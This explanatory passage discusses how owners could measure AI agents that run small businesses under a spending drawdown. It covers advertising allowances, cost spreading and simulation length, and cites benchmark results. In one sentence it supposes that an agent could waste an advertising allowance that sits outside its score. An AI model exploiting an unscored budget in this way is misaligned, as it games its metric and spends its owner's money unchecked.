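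The owner could set aside an advertising allowance that doesn't count towards the drawdown. With an allowance of 20, the agent could test several advertisements without approaching its limit. But it could also waste the whole 20 without affecting its score, so the owner would have to check where the money went. Alternatively, the owner could spread the cost of an advertisement over the weeks in which customers usually respond. Worthwhile advertising would then look less like a loss, but the owner would take longer to notice when an advertisement isn't working.

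A longer measurement period gives investments more time to pay off. When Chen and colleagues shortened their simulation from 500 days to 50, none of the models they tested finished with more cash than it started with. Make Me a Million-Bench was even shorter, at 77 hours. One of Claude Fable 5.2's businesses, Same Day Funeral Programs, sold $338 of products and lost $503. With another month, its owner might have found out whether the advertising would pay for itself, but might also have lost the rest of the $1,000.
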